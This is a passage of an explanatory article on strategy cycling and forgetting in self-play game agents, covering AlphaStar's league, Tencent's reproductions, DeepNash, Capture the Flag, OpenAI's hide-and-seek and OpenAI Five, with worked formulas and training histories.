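Exploiters made a larger difference to strength. A league of main agents alone had an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The researchers also compared whole leagues by the score each could expect if both sides chose their best mixture of players, which rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The Elo gain from league exploiters may be somewhat inflated, because more than a third of the test opponents were league exploiters.

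### Counting cycles in the full league

Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycles in the full league using about 130 million games, an average of about 320 for each pair of players. They counted a cycle whenever player A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each with a win rate of at least 70%. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 were made up entirely of main agents.

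Part of this difference arises because there were many more possible groups with an exploiter than without one. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculated in *TStarBot-X*, a study of a later system modelled on AlphaStar, that each main agent had contributed about 86 players. On that estimate, there were 2.8 million possible groups of three main players, and about one in 14,000 formed a cycle. About 118 million groups included at least one exploiter, and about one in 40 of these formed a cycle. A group was therefore still several hundred times more likely to form a cycle if it included an exploiter.

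This is to be expected from specialists, since an exploiter can succeed by beating the main agents with a strategy that loses to many other players. The 3 million cycles show that StarCraft agents can form loops in which each agent beats the next, but not that a single agent would move through such a loop as it trains.

The 200 cycles among main players are more relevant to the question, but they are hard to interpret. The 70% threshold leaves out narrow cycles and would have excluded the one among the three Xiangqi checkpoints described earlier. On the other hand, the total covers all three races, so it may include cycles in which no agent has forgotten anything. For example, a Protoss player might beat a Zerg player that beats a Terran player that beats the Protoss player, all on the same day of training.

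When Protoss main agents played each other, the newer ones consistently beat the older ones. The Nash mixture of the league also kept shifting to recent players. Player 40, for instance, had a share of the mixture from its creation on day 20 until day 25, when newer players completely dominated it. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that the latest strategies largely dominated earlier ones "without much forgetting or cycling". The mixture alone would be weak evidence that any single agent could still beat older players, because an old player that beats the newest agent can have no share if another recent player beats both. The direct results between main agents provide most of the missing evidence.

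DeepMind used the rock-paper-scissors story to argue for building the league, but it has not described a main agent that returned to an old strategy after going through its counters. The observed cycles are groups of players that beat one another in a loop, and most of these groups include exploiters. The observed forgetting comes from the small experiment with plain self-play. The league may have prevented main agents from cycling, but without a full-length run of plain self-play for comparison, it is unknown how much they would have cycled otherwise.

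### A copy of the league that lost its variety

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's method with far less computing power. They trained agents to play Zerg against Zerg on one map, in a league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. AlphaStar's league as a whole processed training data about 50 times as fast as theirs.

Within five days, the agents were mainly building Zerglings, Roaches, Banelings, Queens and Ravagers. Other units gradually disappeared. An earlier 20-day run with a different network ended with much the same mix.

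The copy failed because its exploiters were too weak, not because the main agent lost the ability to beat its predecessors. Prioritised fictitious self-play was enough to make the main agent consistently surpass its past versions, but not to make it discover new or robust strategies, which the exploiters should have supplied. With AlphaStar's schedule, a single exploiter period would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters could not catch up with the main agent, which was never reset.

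The summaries of human strategies also lost their influence as training continued, and the main agent moved away from the openings it was supposed to follow. The drift stopped when the researchers rewarded the agent for following these openings all the time instead of a quarter of the time, but the agent then improved much more slowly.

It is unclear whether the lost variety did any harm. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's own games against human players and found that its Zerg agent built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players. Either the alternatives are hard to discover or good play in this matchup doesn't need them. Building the other units is a faded behaviour, and only games against opponents who use those units well could show whether the agent had also lost the ability to defend against them.

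The researchers responded by giving exploiters better starting points. They trained six agents to imitate human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and some exploiters began from these agents. Others continued from a promising earlier exploiter. The researchers also gave the main agent a few handwritten rules, such as preparing anti-aircraft units after seeing enemy aircraft. The new league used a much wider range of units, and on day 33 its main agent beat almost all of the 117 players created by then. The researchers made several changes together, so the comparison does not show which of them restored the variety.

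Han and colleagues also saw the main agent react in a way they call overfitting to an exploiter. At one stage, a strong exploiter walled off its base and quickly produced Mutalisks, which fly. The main agent began to build Spore Crawlers, an anti-aircraft defence, whenever it saw a wall, even when it had seen no aircraft. An opponent who built the same wall and then attacked on the ground would benefit, because the main agent would have wasted resources on Spore Crawlers. Matching the main agent mostly with its hardest opponents probably encourages such reactions, because one successful exploiter can take up much of its practice.

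### ROA-Star's more focused exploiters

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, found a related problem when they re-created AlphaStar's league for Protoss and trained it for ten days. The exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. Vinyals and colleagues had seen the main exploiters decline in the original league too, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues thought their main agent still had weaknesses that the exploiters were no longer finding.

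Testing agents against new opponents can help decide between these explanations, because a robust agent should also do well against them. Huang and colleagues built a second league, ROA-Star, with different exploiters, and tested its main agent and that of the AlphaStar copy against every player in both leagues. The AlphaStar copy's main agent won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its worst opponent. ROA-Star's main agent won 84.1% on average and 44% against its worst opponent.

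This supports the second explanation in the copy's case. The original AlphaStar may have been different, because the copy's main agent trained for only about a twentieth as many steps, and the copy's main exploiters had at most a tenth as many between resets. But the original lost to cannon rushes, which suggests that its exploiters missed something too.

ROA-Star kept AlphaStar's kind of exploiter for 20% of resets. In another 50%, the exploiter started from the imitating agent and practised a human strategy that the main agent carried out badly. In the remaining 30%, it started from the current main agent and refined one of that agent's most successful strategies. Both new kinds practised only one strategy until the next reset.

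A separate change helped the agents to react. One part of the network estimated the opponent's hidden units and buildings from what was visible, and the agents earned a reward for scouting that improved the estimate. In a five-day experiment, Huang and colleagues compared the main agents from several versions of the league by their worst result against one another:

| Version | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
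| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters that practised random human strategies | 12% |
| With opponent prediction only | 19% |
| With the new exploiters only | 21% |
| With both | 50% |

Opponent prediction helped almost as much as better exploiters. It raised the win rate against one attack with Stalkers, a ground unit, from 22% to 52%. Some of the copy's weakness therefore came from failing to detect what the opponent was doing, and in a payoff table that failure would look much like forgetting.

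ROA-Star also played 20 games against each of three professionals, who could study its play between games. It started well, but its win rate fell as they learned its patterns, and it finished with two 10–10 results and one 12–8 win. AlphaStar's human opponents had much less chance to do this because its online games were anonymous.

### DeepNash and self-play that settles down

League training is meant to stop cycles by supplying the right opponents. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, changes the learning rule instead. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank normally stays hidden until it fights, so good players have to be unpredictable.

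Matching pennies is a much simpler game that also requires players to mix their choices. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ, so at equilibrium both choose heads half the time. If the first player chooses heads too often, the second learns to choose tails, the first then switches to tails, and the second switches to heads. A learning rule that only makes successful actions more likely can keep the players circling the equilibrium without getting closer.

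Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this with a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy for each player and change the rewards so that moving away from it has a cost.
2. Let both players learn in the modified game until their policies stop changing.
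3. Make these policies the new references and start again.

In the first step, a player's reward for action a, when the opponent chooses b, becomes

new reward = old reward − η log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) + η log( π′(b) / π′_ref(b) )

Here π is the player's policy, π′ is the opponent's, and η sets the size of the penalty. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and gains reward when the opponent does the same relative to its own reference. As a result, both players converge exponentially to a single fixed point. This point differs from the real game's equilibrium because it is biased towards the references, but each repetition brings it closer. A larger η makes learning steadier but increases the bias, so more repetitions may be needed.

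In the researchers' example, η is 0.2 and both reference strategies are 99.9% heads. The players settle on playing heads about 90% and 26% of the time. Repeating the calculation with these values as references gives about 47% and 39%, much closer to the equilibrium of 50%.

Fictitious self-play guarantees only that the mixture of all versions approaches an equilibrium. In DeepNash's method, the latest policy itself approaches one, so the program needs no collection of old opponents. However, the proof assumes exact calculations, which DeepNash's neural network only approximates. Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash reaches an approximate equilibrium in Stratego, but they also say that the game is too large to compute the best reply to a policy, which is needed to measure how far the policy is from an equilibrium.

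Their main evidence is therefore DeepNash's playing strength. It won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs and 42 of 50 against people on the Gravon website. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, question how much the Gravon result shows, because most strong players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

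### Strong play without a league

Sokota and colleagues developed a stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos, which also learns by self-play with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They start with a strong penalty and large learning steps and reduce both during training. This is meant to keep learning from becoming "cyclical, divergent, or chaotic". When they weakened the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then became too predictable to keep learning and was often easy to exploit. The program remained weak if they reduced the penalty too slowly.

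Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had three weeks to find a weakness, so the match was a demanding test of whether a person could exploit it. The published training curve is less informative about cycles because it rates the checkpoints against one fixed opponent. Later checkpoints could score higher against that opponent even if the checkpoints beat one another in a circle.

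Generals.io is a real-time strategy game with hidden information, and is simpler than StarCraft. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with plain self-play on four GPUs for seven days. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings of a public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Superhuman play in a real-time game with hidden information therefore does not always require a league. StarCraft may still require one, since it has many more strategies to discover.

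The best version of the Generals.io agent used a running average of the network's parameters over training instead of the latest values. In Ataraxos, a running average also played at least as well as the latest network, and its performance varied less between training runs. Averaging would help if the network were circling a good policy, because the average would lie nearer the centre. But averaging also removes random fluctuations, so the improvement is not evidence of a cycle.

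*Digital Red Queen* (2026) measured how past opponents affect cycles, whereas AlphaStar's ablations measured only ratings and the worst result against an old version. The paper uses Core War, a game in which short programs fight inside a simulated computer. A language model repeatedly writes new programs to defeat earlier ones. When the number of past opponents increased from one to ten, the number of three-program cycles fell by 77%. No neural network learns to play in this experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how often StarCraft agents would cycle.

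## Behaviours that appeared and faded in the Capture the Flag agents

DeepMind measured how often several behaviours occurred as its Capture the Flag agents trained, whereas it described AlphaStar's abandoned rushes only in words. The Capture the Flag agents' habit of following a teammate who was carrying the flag became very common and then almost disappeared.

### The game and the 30 agents

Each team has a base with a flag. To score, a player touches the opponents' flag in their base, carries it home and touches their own team's flag. This works only while their own team's flag is at home, so a team that leaves its base open may be unable to score. Players can tag opponents, who then return to their own base after a delay. A tagged carrier drops the flag, and a teammate can pick it up. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Training games were two against two, on maps that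 changed from game to game.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained the 30 agents for about 450,000 games each. To set up a game, their system picked one agent at random and then drew three more. Each candidate's weight in the draw depended on p, the first agent's estimated chance of beating it:

weight = exp( −(p − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ), with σ = 1/6

A candidate as strong as the first agent has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.61 if the first agent would win two thirds of the time, and to 0.03 if it would win 95%. The system then split the four agents into teams at random, so the same rule chose both partners and opponents. Unlike AlphaStar's league, it used only current agents, not frozen older versions, so no agent practised against a tactic once it had left the population.

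An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because the result came too late to show which of its thousands of actions had helped. Each agent therefore had its own set of rewards and penalties for 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or conceding a capture. These rewards evolved along with the agents. The system periodically compared an agent with another by estimating how two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. If the agent was too weak, it copied the better agent's network, rewards and training settings. Nearly every inherited reward and setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down, and the new copy played 1,000 games before it could change again.

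Jaderberg and colleagues write that an agent was overwritten if its estimated chance of winning was below 70%. Taken literally, this would let a weaker agent overwrite a stronger one, so they probably meant that the better agent's chance had to be above 70%. Their formula adds the ratings of a team's players, so a lead of about 74 Elo points per player would be enough to reach that threshold. The simulated football study *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* used the same method with 32 agents but required a much smaller lead, since an agent could be overwritten once its chance of winning fell below 47%.

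### How the researchers counted behaviours

The researchers cut games into two-second clips and described each moment by 56 hand-chosen yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent could see its teammate, which room it was in and who held each flag. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical model sorted the clips into 32 clusters of similar play. The researchers recognised familiar tactics in these clusters, including following a teammate, defending the home base and "camping", which means waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear.

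For each agent they analysed, the researchers recorded 1,000 games in which two copies of it played two scripted bots of medium skill, called Bot 3. They then measured how much of each game the agent spent in each cluster.

Because the opponent was always the same, a decline in these counts can't be an agent's immediate reaction to stronger opponents. The agent had changed, and so had its partner, a copy of it. But fully trained agents won almost every game against Bot 3, and a flag carrier in little danger hardly needs an escort. Agents late in training may have followed each other more often against equally strong opponents.

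Sorting each clip into only one cluster could also exaggerate a behaviour's decline. An agent that spends more time defending its base has less time for everything else. If an agent still escorts its teammate but from a little further away, those clips might be put in a different cluster. An agent can follow a carrier only while its teammate has the flag, so the count also depends on how long each carry takes. A better measure would be the share of carrying time that the other agent spends following.

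### The course of the three behaviours

Jaderberg and colleagues divide the 450,000 games into three phases, although the training procedure was the same throughout, and plot how often three of the 32 behaviour clusters occurred in each. The three are camping in the opponents' base, following a teammate and defending the home base. The agents discovered camping in the early phase, when their rewards put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Following became very common midway through training and later mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end. By then, the agents' reward for tagging an opponent and their penalty for conceding a capture had both doubled relative to their other rewards.

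Other measurements help to date the middle phase. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an article that accompanied the study's publication in *Science*, shows the agents overtaking average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000. Of the points compared, the agents' overall mix of behaviours was closest to that of the human players at 200,000 games. It then moved away from human play while the agents' ratings kept rising, to nearly 1,600.

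Only following teammates clearly fits the definition of a faded behaviour. The researchers don't report that camping declined, and trained agents still did it. Home defence apparently declined before its reported resurgence. That return alone doesn't establish a strategy cycle, and the researchers report no early version that beats a late one. Jaderberg and colleagues connect the return with the larger penalty for conceding captures, which would be enough to explain it without a cycle.

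### Possible reasons for the decline of following

In their 2019 article, the developers attribute the decline in following teammates to the agents learning to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". This is plausible, because a follower can rescue a dropped flag but leaves nobody at home to protect the team's own flag. The late rise of home defence is also consistent with this explanation.

There is little direct evidence, however, that teamwork improved as following declined. In one experiment, pairs of agents collected flags on unfamiliar maps without any opponents. The full agents averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 23 for a version with a simpler network and 14 for the scripted bots. The trained agents did work well together, but the published comparison includes no pair from the middle of training, so it can't show whether their teamwork had improved. The rising ratings don't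 show this either, because better aim or navigation could have made the agents stronger even if they had dropped a useful tactic.

Opponents may instead have learned to counter agents that follow a teammate. Late agents had twice the relative reward for tagging that earlier agents had, and trained agents succeeded in 80% of their tag attempts, compared with 48% for humans. If good taggers can quickly remove both the carrier and the escort, staying together is less attractive. Games against Bot 3 can't test this explanation because Bot 3 does not learn.

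It is less likely that the agents lost the ability to follow a teammate. Jaderberg and colleagues break down one example game by a trained agent into its behaviours, and following a teammate is among them. The agent could evidently still do it, though one game does not show how well.

Late agents may have forgotten how to beat a team whose members follow each other, since the population contained fewer and fewer such teams to practise against. The evaluation tournaments included snapshots from different points in training, but they mixed agents at random into teams and summarised the results as individual ratings. Adding up these ratings cannot show whether two particular agents are stronger together, which is the advantage an escort is meant to provide.

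Highly rated agents can also have a serious weakness. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional game testers learned to beat the trained agents consistently by working out which routes the agents used most and avoiding those routes. When the map changed from game to game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

Finally, replacing agents could have removed the habit of following teammates even if it was still useful, because an agent that overwrites another overwrites all of its habits. If a few agents aim better but rarely follow, their copies will spread because of their aim, and following will decline with the agents that used it. Rewards can spread in the same way. A reward can double through four increases of 20%, or in one step if the agent copies another whose reward is already twice as high. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population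 diverse among the limitations of their method.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of forgetting would match pairs of late agents against pairs from the middle of training that still follow their teammates. The late pairs would probably win most games because they are stronger overall. If they did worse against these pairs than against equally strong pairs that don't follow, they would have a weakness against the tactic. That weakness would count as forgetting only if an earlier version of the late agents had coped better.

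To find out why following declined, researchers could give some late agents a small extra reward for it and train them until they follow again. Identical agents would train for the same time without the reward. Comparing the two groups against midway and late opponents would show whether the tactic still helps. The researchers could also count following separately for each agent and compare the counts with the family tree of replacements, which DeepMind has published for the population. The explanations predict different results:

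| Explanation | Following helps against midway opponents | Following helps against late opponents | Decline within the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better teamwork replaced it | No | No | Gradual or sudden |
| Opponents learned to answer it | Yes | No | Gradual or sudden |
| Agents lost the ability | Yes | Yes | Gradual, within each line of agents |
| Replacement removed its users | Yes | Yes | Sudden, when one agent overwrites another |

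More than one explanation may be true, so real results would probably be less tidy. The published curves are compatible with every row.

Agents in the football study first ran straight at the ball, then did so less as the reward for it lost weight and teammates began to spread out. Their penalty for conceding a goal also fell towards zero and returned late in training, much as home defence came back in Capture the Flag. To check whether the agents had learned to cooperate, the researchers placed an early and a late snapshot of the same agent in a prepared position, with the ball at its feet and a free teammate on one side. In 100 trials for each side, the early snapshot's team completed 0 passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other, while the late snapshot's team completed 76 and 56. A similar test in Capture the Flag could place an agent beside a teammate who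 has just taken the flag, against opponents of different strengths.

### Hide-and-seek, where the answers are visible

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents also changed tactics repeatedly, but the reasons are much easier to see. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes games between teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders are rewarded while no seeker can see any of them. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Either team can lock an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

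| Games played | New tactic | What it overcame |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes | Chasing |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | Shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps away and lock them | Movable ramps |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | Locked ramps |
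| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes as well | Box riding |

(Riding a box works because the simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground.)

In hide-and-seek, seekers cannot move a ramp that the hiders have locked. If seekers then stop moving ramps, the rules are enough to explain the change, and no tournament is needed to show that the hiders have found a counter. In Capture the Flag, no later tactic prevents an agent from following a teammate.

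The sequence is not a strategy cycle, because the hiders never return to an earlier way of playing. Ramps made shelters nearly useless for a while, but the hiders added a step that made shelters work again. Not every response works completely. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often lack the time to lock them all.

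How far the agents progress through the sequence also depends on their environment. When the researchers removed the walls, the agents reached only four of the six stages (counting the initial chasing), and they reached only two when the games were less varied. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisits the game with a pretrained agent that can reason about its failures, and reports similar tool use and counter-strategies. The similarity suggests that the game itself accounts for much of the sequence, though the agent's pretraining may have included descriptions of the original experiment.

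Baker and colleagues also tested whether agents had lost an ability during training, which the Capture the Flag study did not do. They had agents from all six stages watch six boxes slide left or right until a wall hid them, then used a small added network to predict from each agent's memory how many boxes had gone each way. Agents from the first stage did extremely well, far better than those from any later stage, even though the later agents were much more sophisticated players. This loss would count as forgetting only if keeping track of hidden boxes could still have helped the later agents to hide or seek, which the experiment did not test.

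## OpenAI Five and the use of past versions as opponents

Unlike the Capture the Flag agents, OpenAI's Dota 2 program also trained against its own past versions, in one game out of five.

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, a character who grows stronger by earning gold and experience. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base along three paths, or lanes. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the opponents' base. OpenAI Five controlled each of its heroes with a copy of the same network. The system trained from June 2018 to April 2019, when it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

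### Strategy collapse and the opponent pool

OpenAI (2018) announced the program that June and said that the agents played against past versions to avoid "strategy collapse". Berner and colleagues later explained this as the risk that an agent will forget how to play against a wide variety of opponents, because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its latest past version. They do not describe a run in which this happened.

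A copy of the agent joins the pool of past versions every ten iterations, or about every ten minutes. Each version i in the pool has a score q(i), which sets its chance p(i) of being the next past opponent:

p(i) = e^q(i) / (sum of e^q(j) over all versions j)

A new copy starts with the highest score in the pool. If the agent loses to a past version, no score changes. If it wins, the beaten version's score falls:

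new q(i) = q(i) − 0.01 / (N × p(i))

Here N is the number of versions in the pool. Dividing by p(i) means that the score of a version that plays half as often falls twice as much with each defeat. However often a version plays, its score therefore falls by an average of 0.01 × x / N per game against the pool, where x is the agent's win rate against that version.

Take the three past players from the AlphaStar example, which the agent beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. If all three scores start at zero, the first defeat costs any of them 0.01. If the win rates stay the same and no new versions join, the average scores after 1,000 games are −3.0, −1.67 and −0.67. The shares of games then develop like this:

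| Games against the pool | Version it beats 90% of the time | Version it beats 50% of the time | Version it beats 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 300 | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 25% | 68% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

The rule is slow to respond to forgetting because scores never rise. Suppose that after 1,000 games the agent can no longer beat the first version. That version's score stays at −3.0, and it gets as many games as the third version only when the third version's score has also fallen to −3.0, which takes another 3,500 games. AlphaStar's league would react sooner because it sets each opponent's share of games from current win-rate estimates.

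Berner and colleagues plot the pool at several points early in training. At first, only recent versions get many games. Later, the games spread over many more versions, which Berner and colleagues take as a sign that progress had slowed. But the rule would produce some of this spread even with steady progress, because in a larger pool each version plays less often and the scores move apart more slowly. By April 2019 the run had passed 220,000 iterations, enough to add about 22,000 versions.

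No published experiment tests the 20% share of games against past versions. Berner and colleagues varied the batch size, the age of the training data, the number of heroes and several other settings, but they kept the share at 20% in the main run, the later run from scratch and the baseline for the smaller experiments. It is therefore unknown whether OpenAI Five would have collapsed without past opponents or done better with more of them. The closest evidence that past opponents help is AlphaStar's small comparison of training schemes.

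### Ten months of surgery

Most self-play systems train a fixed network on a fixed game. During OpenAI Five's training, the network grew from 43 million parameters to 158 million, the team kept adding items and actions, and Valve, the game's publisher, changed the rules. Retraining from scratch after every change would have taken too long, so the team carried the trained parameters over into each new network, a process it called surgery.

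The new network should at first play exactly like the old one. Suppose part of a network computes 2a + 3b from two inputs, and the developers want to add a third input, c. After surgery it computes 2a + 3b + 0c, which gives the same result. Training can then change the zero if c is useful. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, describe a way to automatically find which parameters belong to which inputs. In their test, which added 12 inputs per hero, the method transferred 98.68% of the parameters. They leave open how to continue training afterwards without disrupting what the network has learned.

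An exact match was not always possible. When the team doubled the size of the network's memory, it had to give the new parameters small random values, and chose the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating. After each surgery, it kept the learning rate at zero for several hours so training could settle.

Changes to the game could cause a regression even if the surgery itself worked. One such change gave the network control of buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the game at once. A handwritten script had made this decision before, and the network was worse at it. Because both sides now misused buyback, the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to such games, and its overall skill dropped. The team responded by introducing the new action in a small share of games and raising the share slowly. If the rating fell, they went back and raised it more slowly.

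Surgery could also weaken the opponent pool, because the team had to apply it to past versions so that they could run on the new code. Berner and colleagues warn that a past version damaged in this way will play worse forever. The agent would beat that version easily, the version's score would fall, and the pool would offer less protection against forgetting whatever it had been good at.

Team members described further trouble in a Reddit question-and-answer session that one of them, nadipity, opened in April 2019. Surgery had often "failed silently", and the agent suddenly behaved very strangely after a restart. In the last weeks before the match against OG, training runs slowly diverged. The team suspected the newly added actions, undid many changes and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. This also removed the network's newly learned control over which items a hero keeps ready for use.

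These restarts affect how to read the published training curve. The run lasted ten months but includes only 180 days of training, partly because the team sometimes abandoned recent training and returned to an earlier checkpoint. Berner and colleagues based their estimate of computing power on a simplified history that leaves out some of the changes and crashes. If the team returned to an earlier checkpoint because of a regression, the final agent's history may not include that regression.

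### Ratings against fixed opponents

OpenAI rated its agents with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo. On its scale, an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. A new checkpoint played 750 games against reference agents whose ratings stayed fixed. The published results use 83 reference agents, mostly past versions of OpenAI Five, with ratings from 0 to 254.

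Rating agents against fixed opponents is a better check for cycles than self-play Elo, because an agent going round a cycle would not keep gaining rating. However, the system chose reference agents within 10 points of the checkpoint where it could, so a strong agent rarely met much older versions. If it had lost the ability to stop a crude attack from early in training, its rating would probably not have shown the loss. Averaging over all the reference agents could also hide a weakness against one of them.

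Changes to the game inflated the ratings of newer agents, because older ones had to play the current version of Dota 2, for which they had not trained. OpenAI (2019) reported that the agent that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost to professionals in August 2018, and noted that this test also favoured the newer agent. The changes alone probably don't explain a lead that large, so a cycle between those two versions is very unlikely. The result is little evidence about the thousands of versions between them.

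Berner and colleagues report that early agents sought large group fights and could not recover if they fell behind, while later ones concentrated gold on their strongest heroes and avoided fights when they were losing. They do not report that the early style came back. OpenAI stored past versions of the agent, so it could have drawn up a payoff table from a sample of them, but it did not publish one.

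### The run from scratch

After the match against OG, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, which used the final version of the game and the network from the start. In about two months, with a fifth of the computing power, Rerun reached a win rate of over 98% against the final OpenAI Five. The team stopped training there, although Rerun was still improving.

Berner and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five, after its many surgeries, had levelled off below the strength that the same network could reach. This is not a regression, since Rerun could overtake OpenAI Five without OpenAI Five getting weaker, and it is not evidence of forgetting either. The older network had learned early habits in a different version of the game, it still carried obsolete inputs, and the team had tried many settings on it during training. Damaged past opponents may also have contributed. Rerun differed in all these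 respects, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The team found a clear regression while working on Rerun. When the agents started to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that enemies can pick up if its owner dies, their rating against the reference opponents fell. When the team repeated the experiment without the item, the rating kept rising, which is good evidence that the item caused the regression. Playing 20% of games against past versions had not prevented it.

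Berner and colleagues suspect that the Rapier made rewards in Rerun swing so much that the network could no longer learn reliable value estimates. Each hero in Rerun still kept part of its own reward. OpenAI Five had learned to use the Rapier without this trouble, but by then its heroes shared all their rewards equally.

### How people beat the 2017 bot

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built a bot for one-on-one games of Dota 2. It beat several leading professionals in August 2017, during the week of The International, the game's main annual tournament. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the professional Pajkatt won a game that Monday by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. The team added this item choice to the training games.

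On the Wednesday, a new version lost a lot of health in the first minutes of each game. This looked like a regression, and the team considered going back to an earlier version. Then they noticed that the rest of its play was excellent, and that it had learned to bait other bots into attacking too aggressively, a new tactic that worked against copies of itself. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter this tactic. In the meantime, the team used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game, and the combination beat the top player Arteezy 10–0.

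OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament play the bot, and in more than 1,000 games they found three kinds of exploit:

- A player attracted the creeps as they appeared and led dozens of them around the map, while the bot's tower slowly fell.
- A player bought two cheap items that gave a large advantage in speed, killed the bot early and built on that lead.
- A very skilled player hit the bot with several spells in quick succession at the start of the game.

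OpenAI thought it could fix these weaknesses as it had fixed the one Pajkatt found, but it does not report doing so. It also does not report that any earlier version had coped better, so the weaknesses are not evidence of forgetting. More likely, self-play had never produced these attacks. In another case, a test player kept beating the bot until the team varied the heroes' health, speed and other properties more widely in training, after which the player began to lose. A pool of past opponents could not have supplied this variety, because it contains only strategies the program has already used.

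### The losses of August 2018

OpenAI Five played its first major public match, the Benchmark, on 5 August 2018. It won the first two games against a team that included four current or former professionals. In the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). The network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% at the start of that game, and it lost.

At The International later that month, OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming and to a team of Chinese stars. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* describes how both teams at times trapped the bots in situations they couldn't escape. Only six days before, OpenAI had begun training the bots under a stricter rule that gave each side a single courier, a unit that delivers items, which the opponents could kill. At the Benchmark, every hero had had its own invulnerable courier, which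 let the bots keep attacking without going home to heal.

OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) does not attribute the two losses to the new rule. It calls for more training, bug fixes and the removal of the last scripts. Berner and colleagues later added that in the final days the team had repeatedly changed the learning rate in the hope of a sudden improvement, which they do not recommend. Because the agent faced stronger opponents, a new rule and hurried changes to training at the same time, it is impossible to tell from the two losses whether it had forgotten anything. The agent then won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams from October 2018 to April 2019. OpenAI attributed the agent's victory over OG to eight times as much training.

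### The public games of April 2019

Winning a few matches does not show that a program is hard to exploit, so OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019. In this event, Arena, it played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. The total includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some of them before play had begun. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. (The article GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the smaller number of wins with the higher percentage.)

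The 42 losses came against 29 teams. One team won ten games, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three others each won three in a row. These figures cannot all be right, because together they require at least 44 human wins. If the two totals and the ten-win record are correct, at least 24 of the 29 teams won only once.

The team with ten wins had a repeatable method. According to the esports site ONE Esports, the team's players avoided group fights and attacked along separate lanes, a tactic called split-pushing. They stopped enemy creeps from reaching their base, which kept its buildings well protected. They also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, and bought items that let them destroy the Ancient quickly once it was exposed. The method kept working because the agent did not learn from these games.

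Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the easy exploits that affect hand-programmed bots. The results partly support this, since only one team out of thousands is known to have won so often. But people had only four days to copy the method, and the overall win rate mostly reflects games against players who weren't using it.

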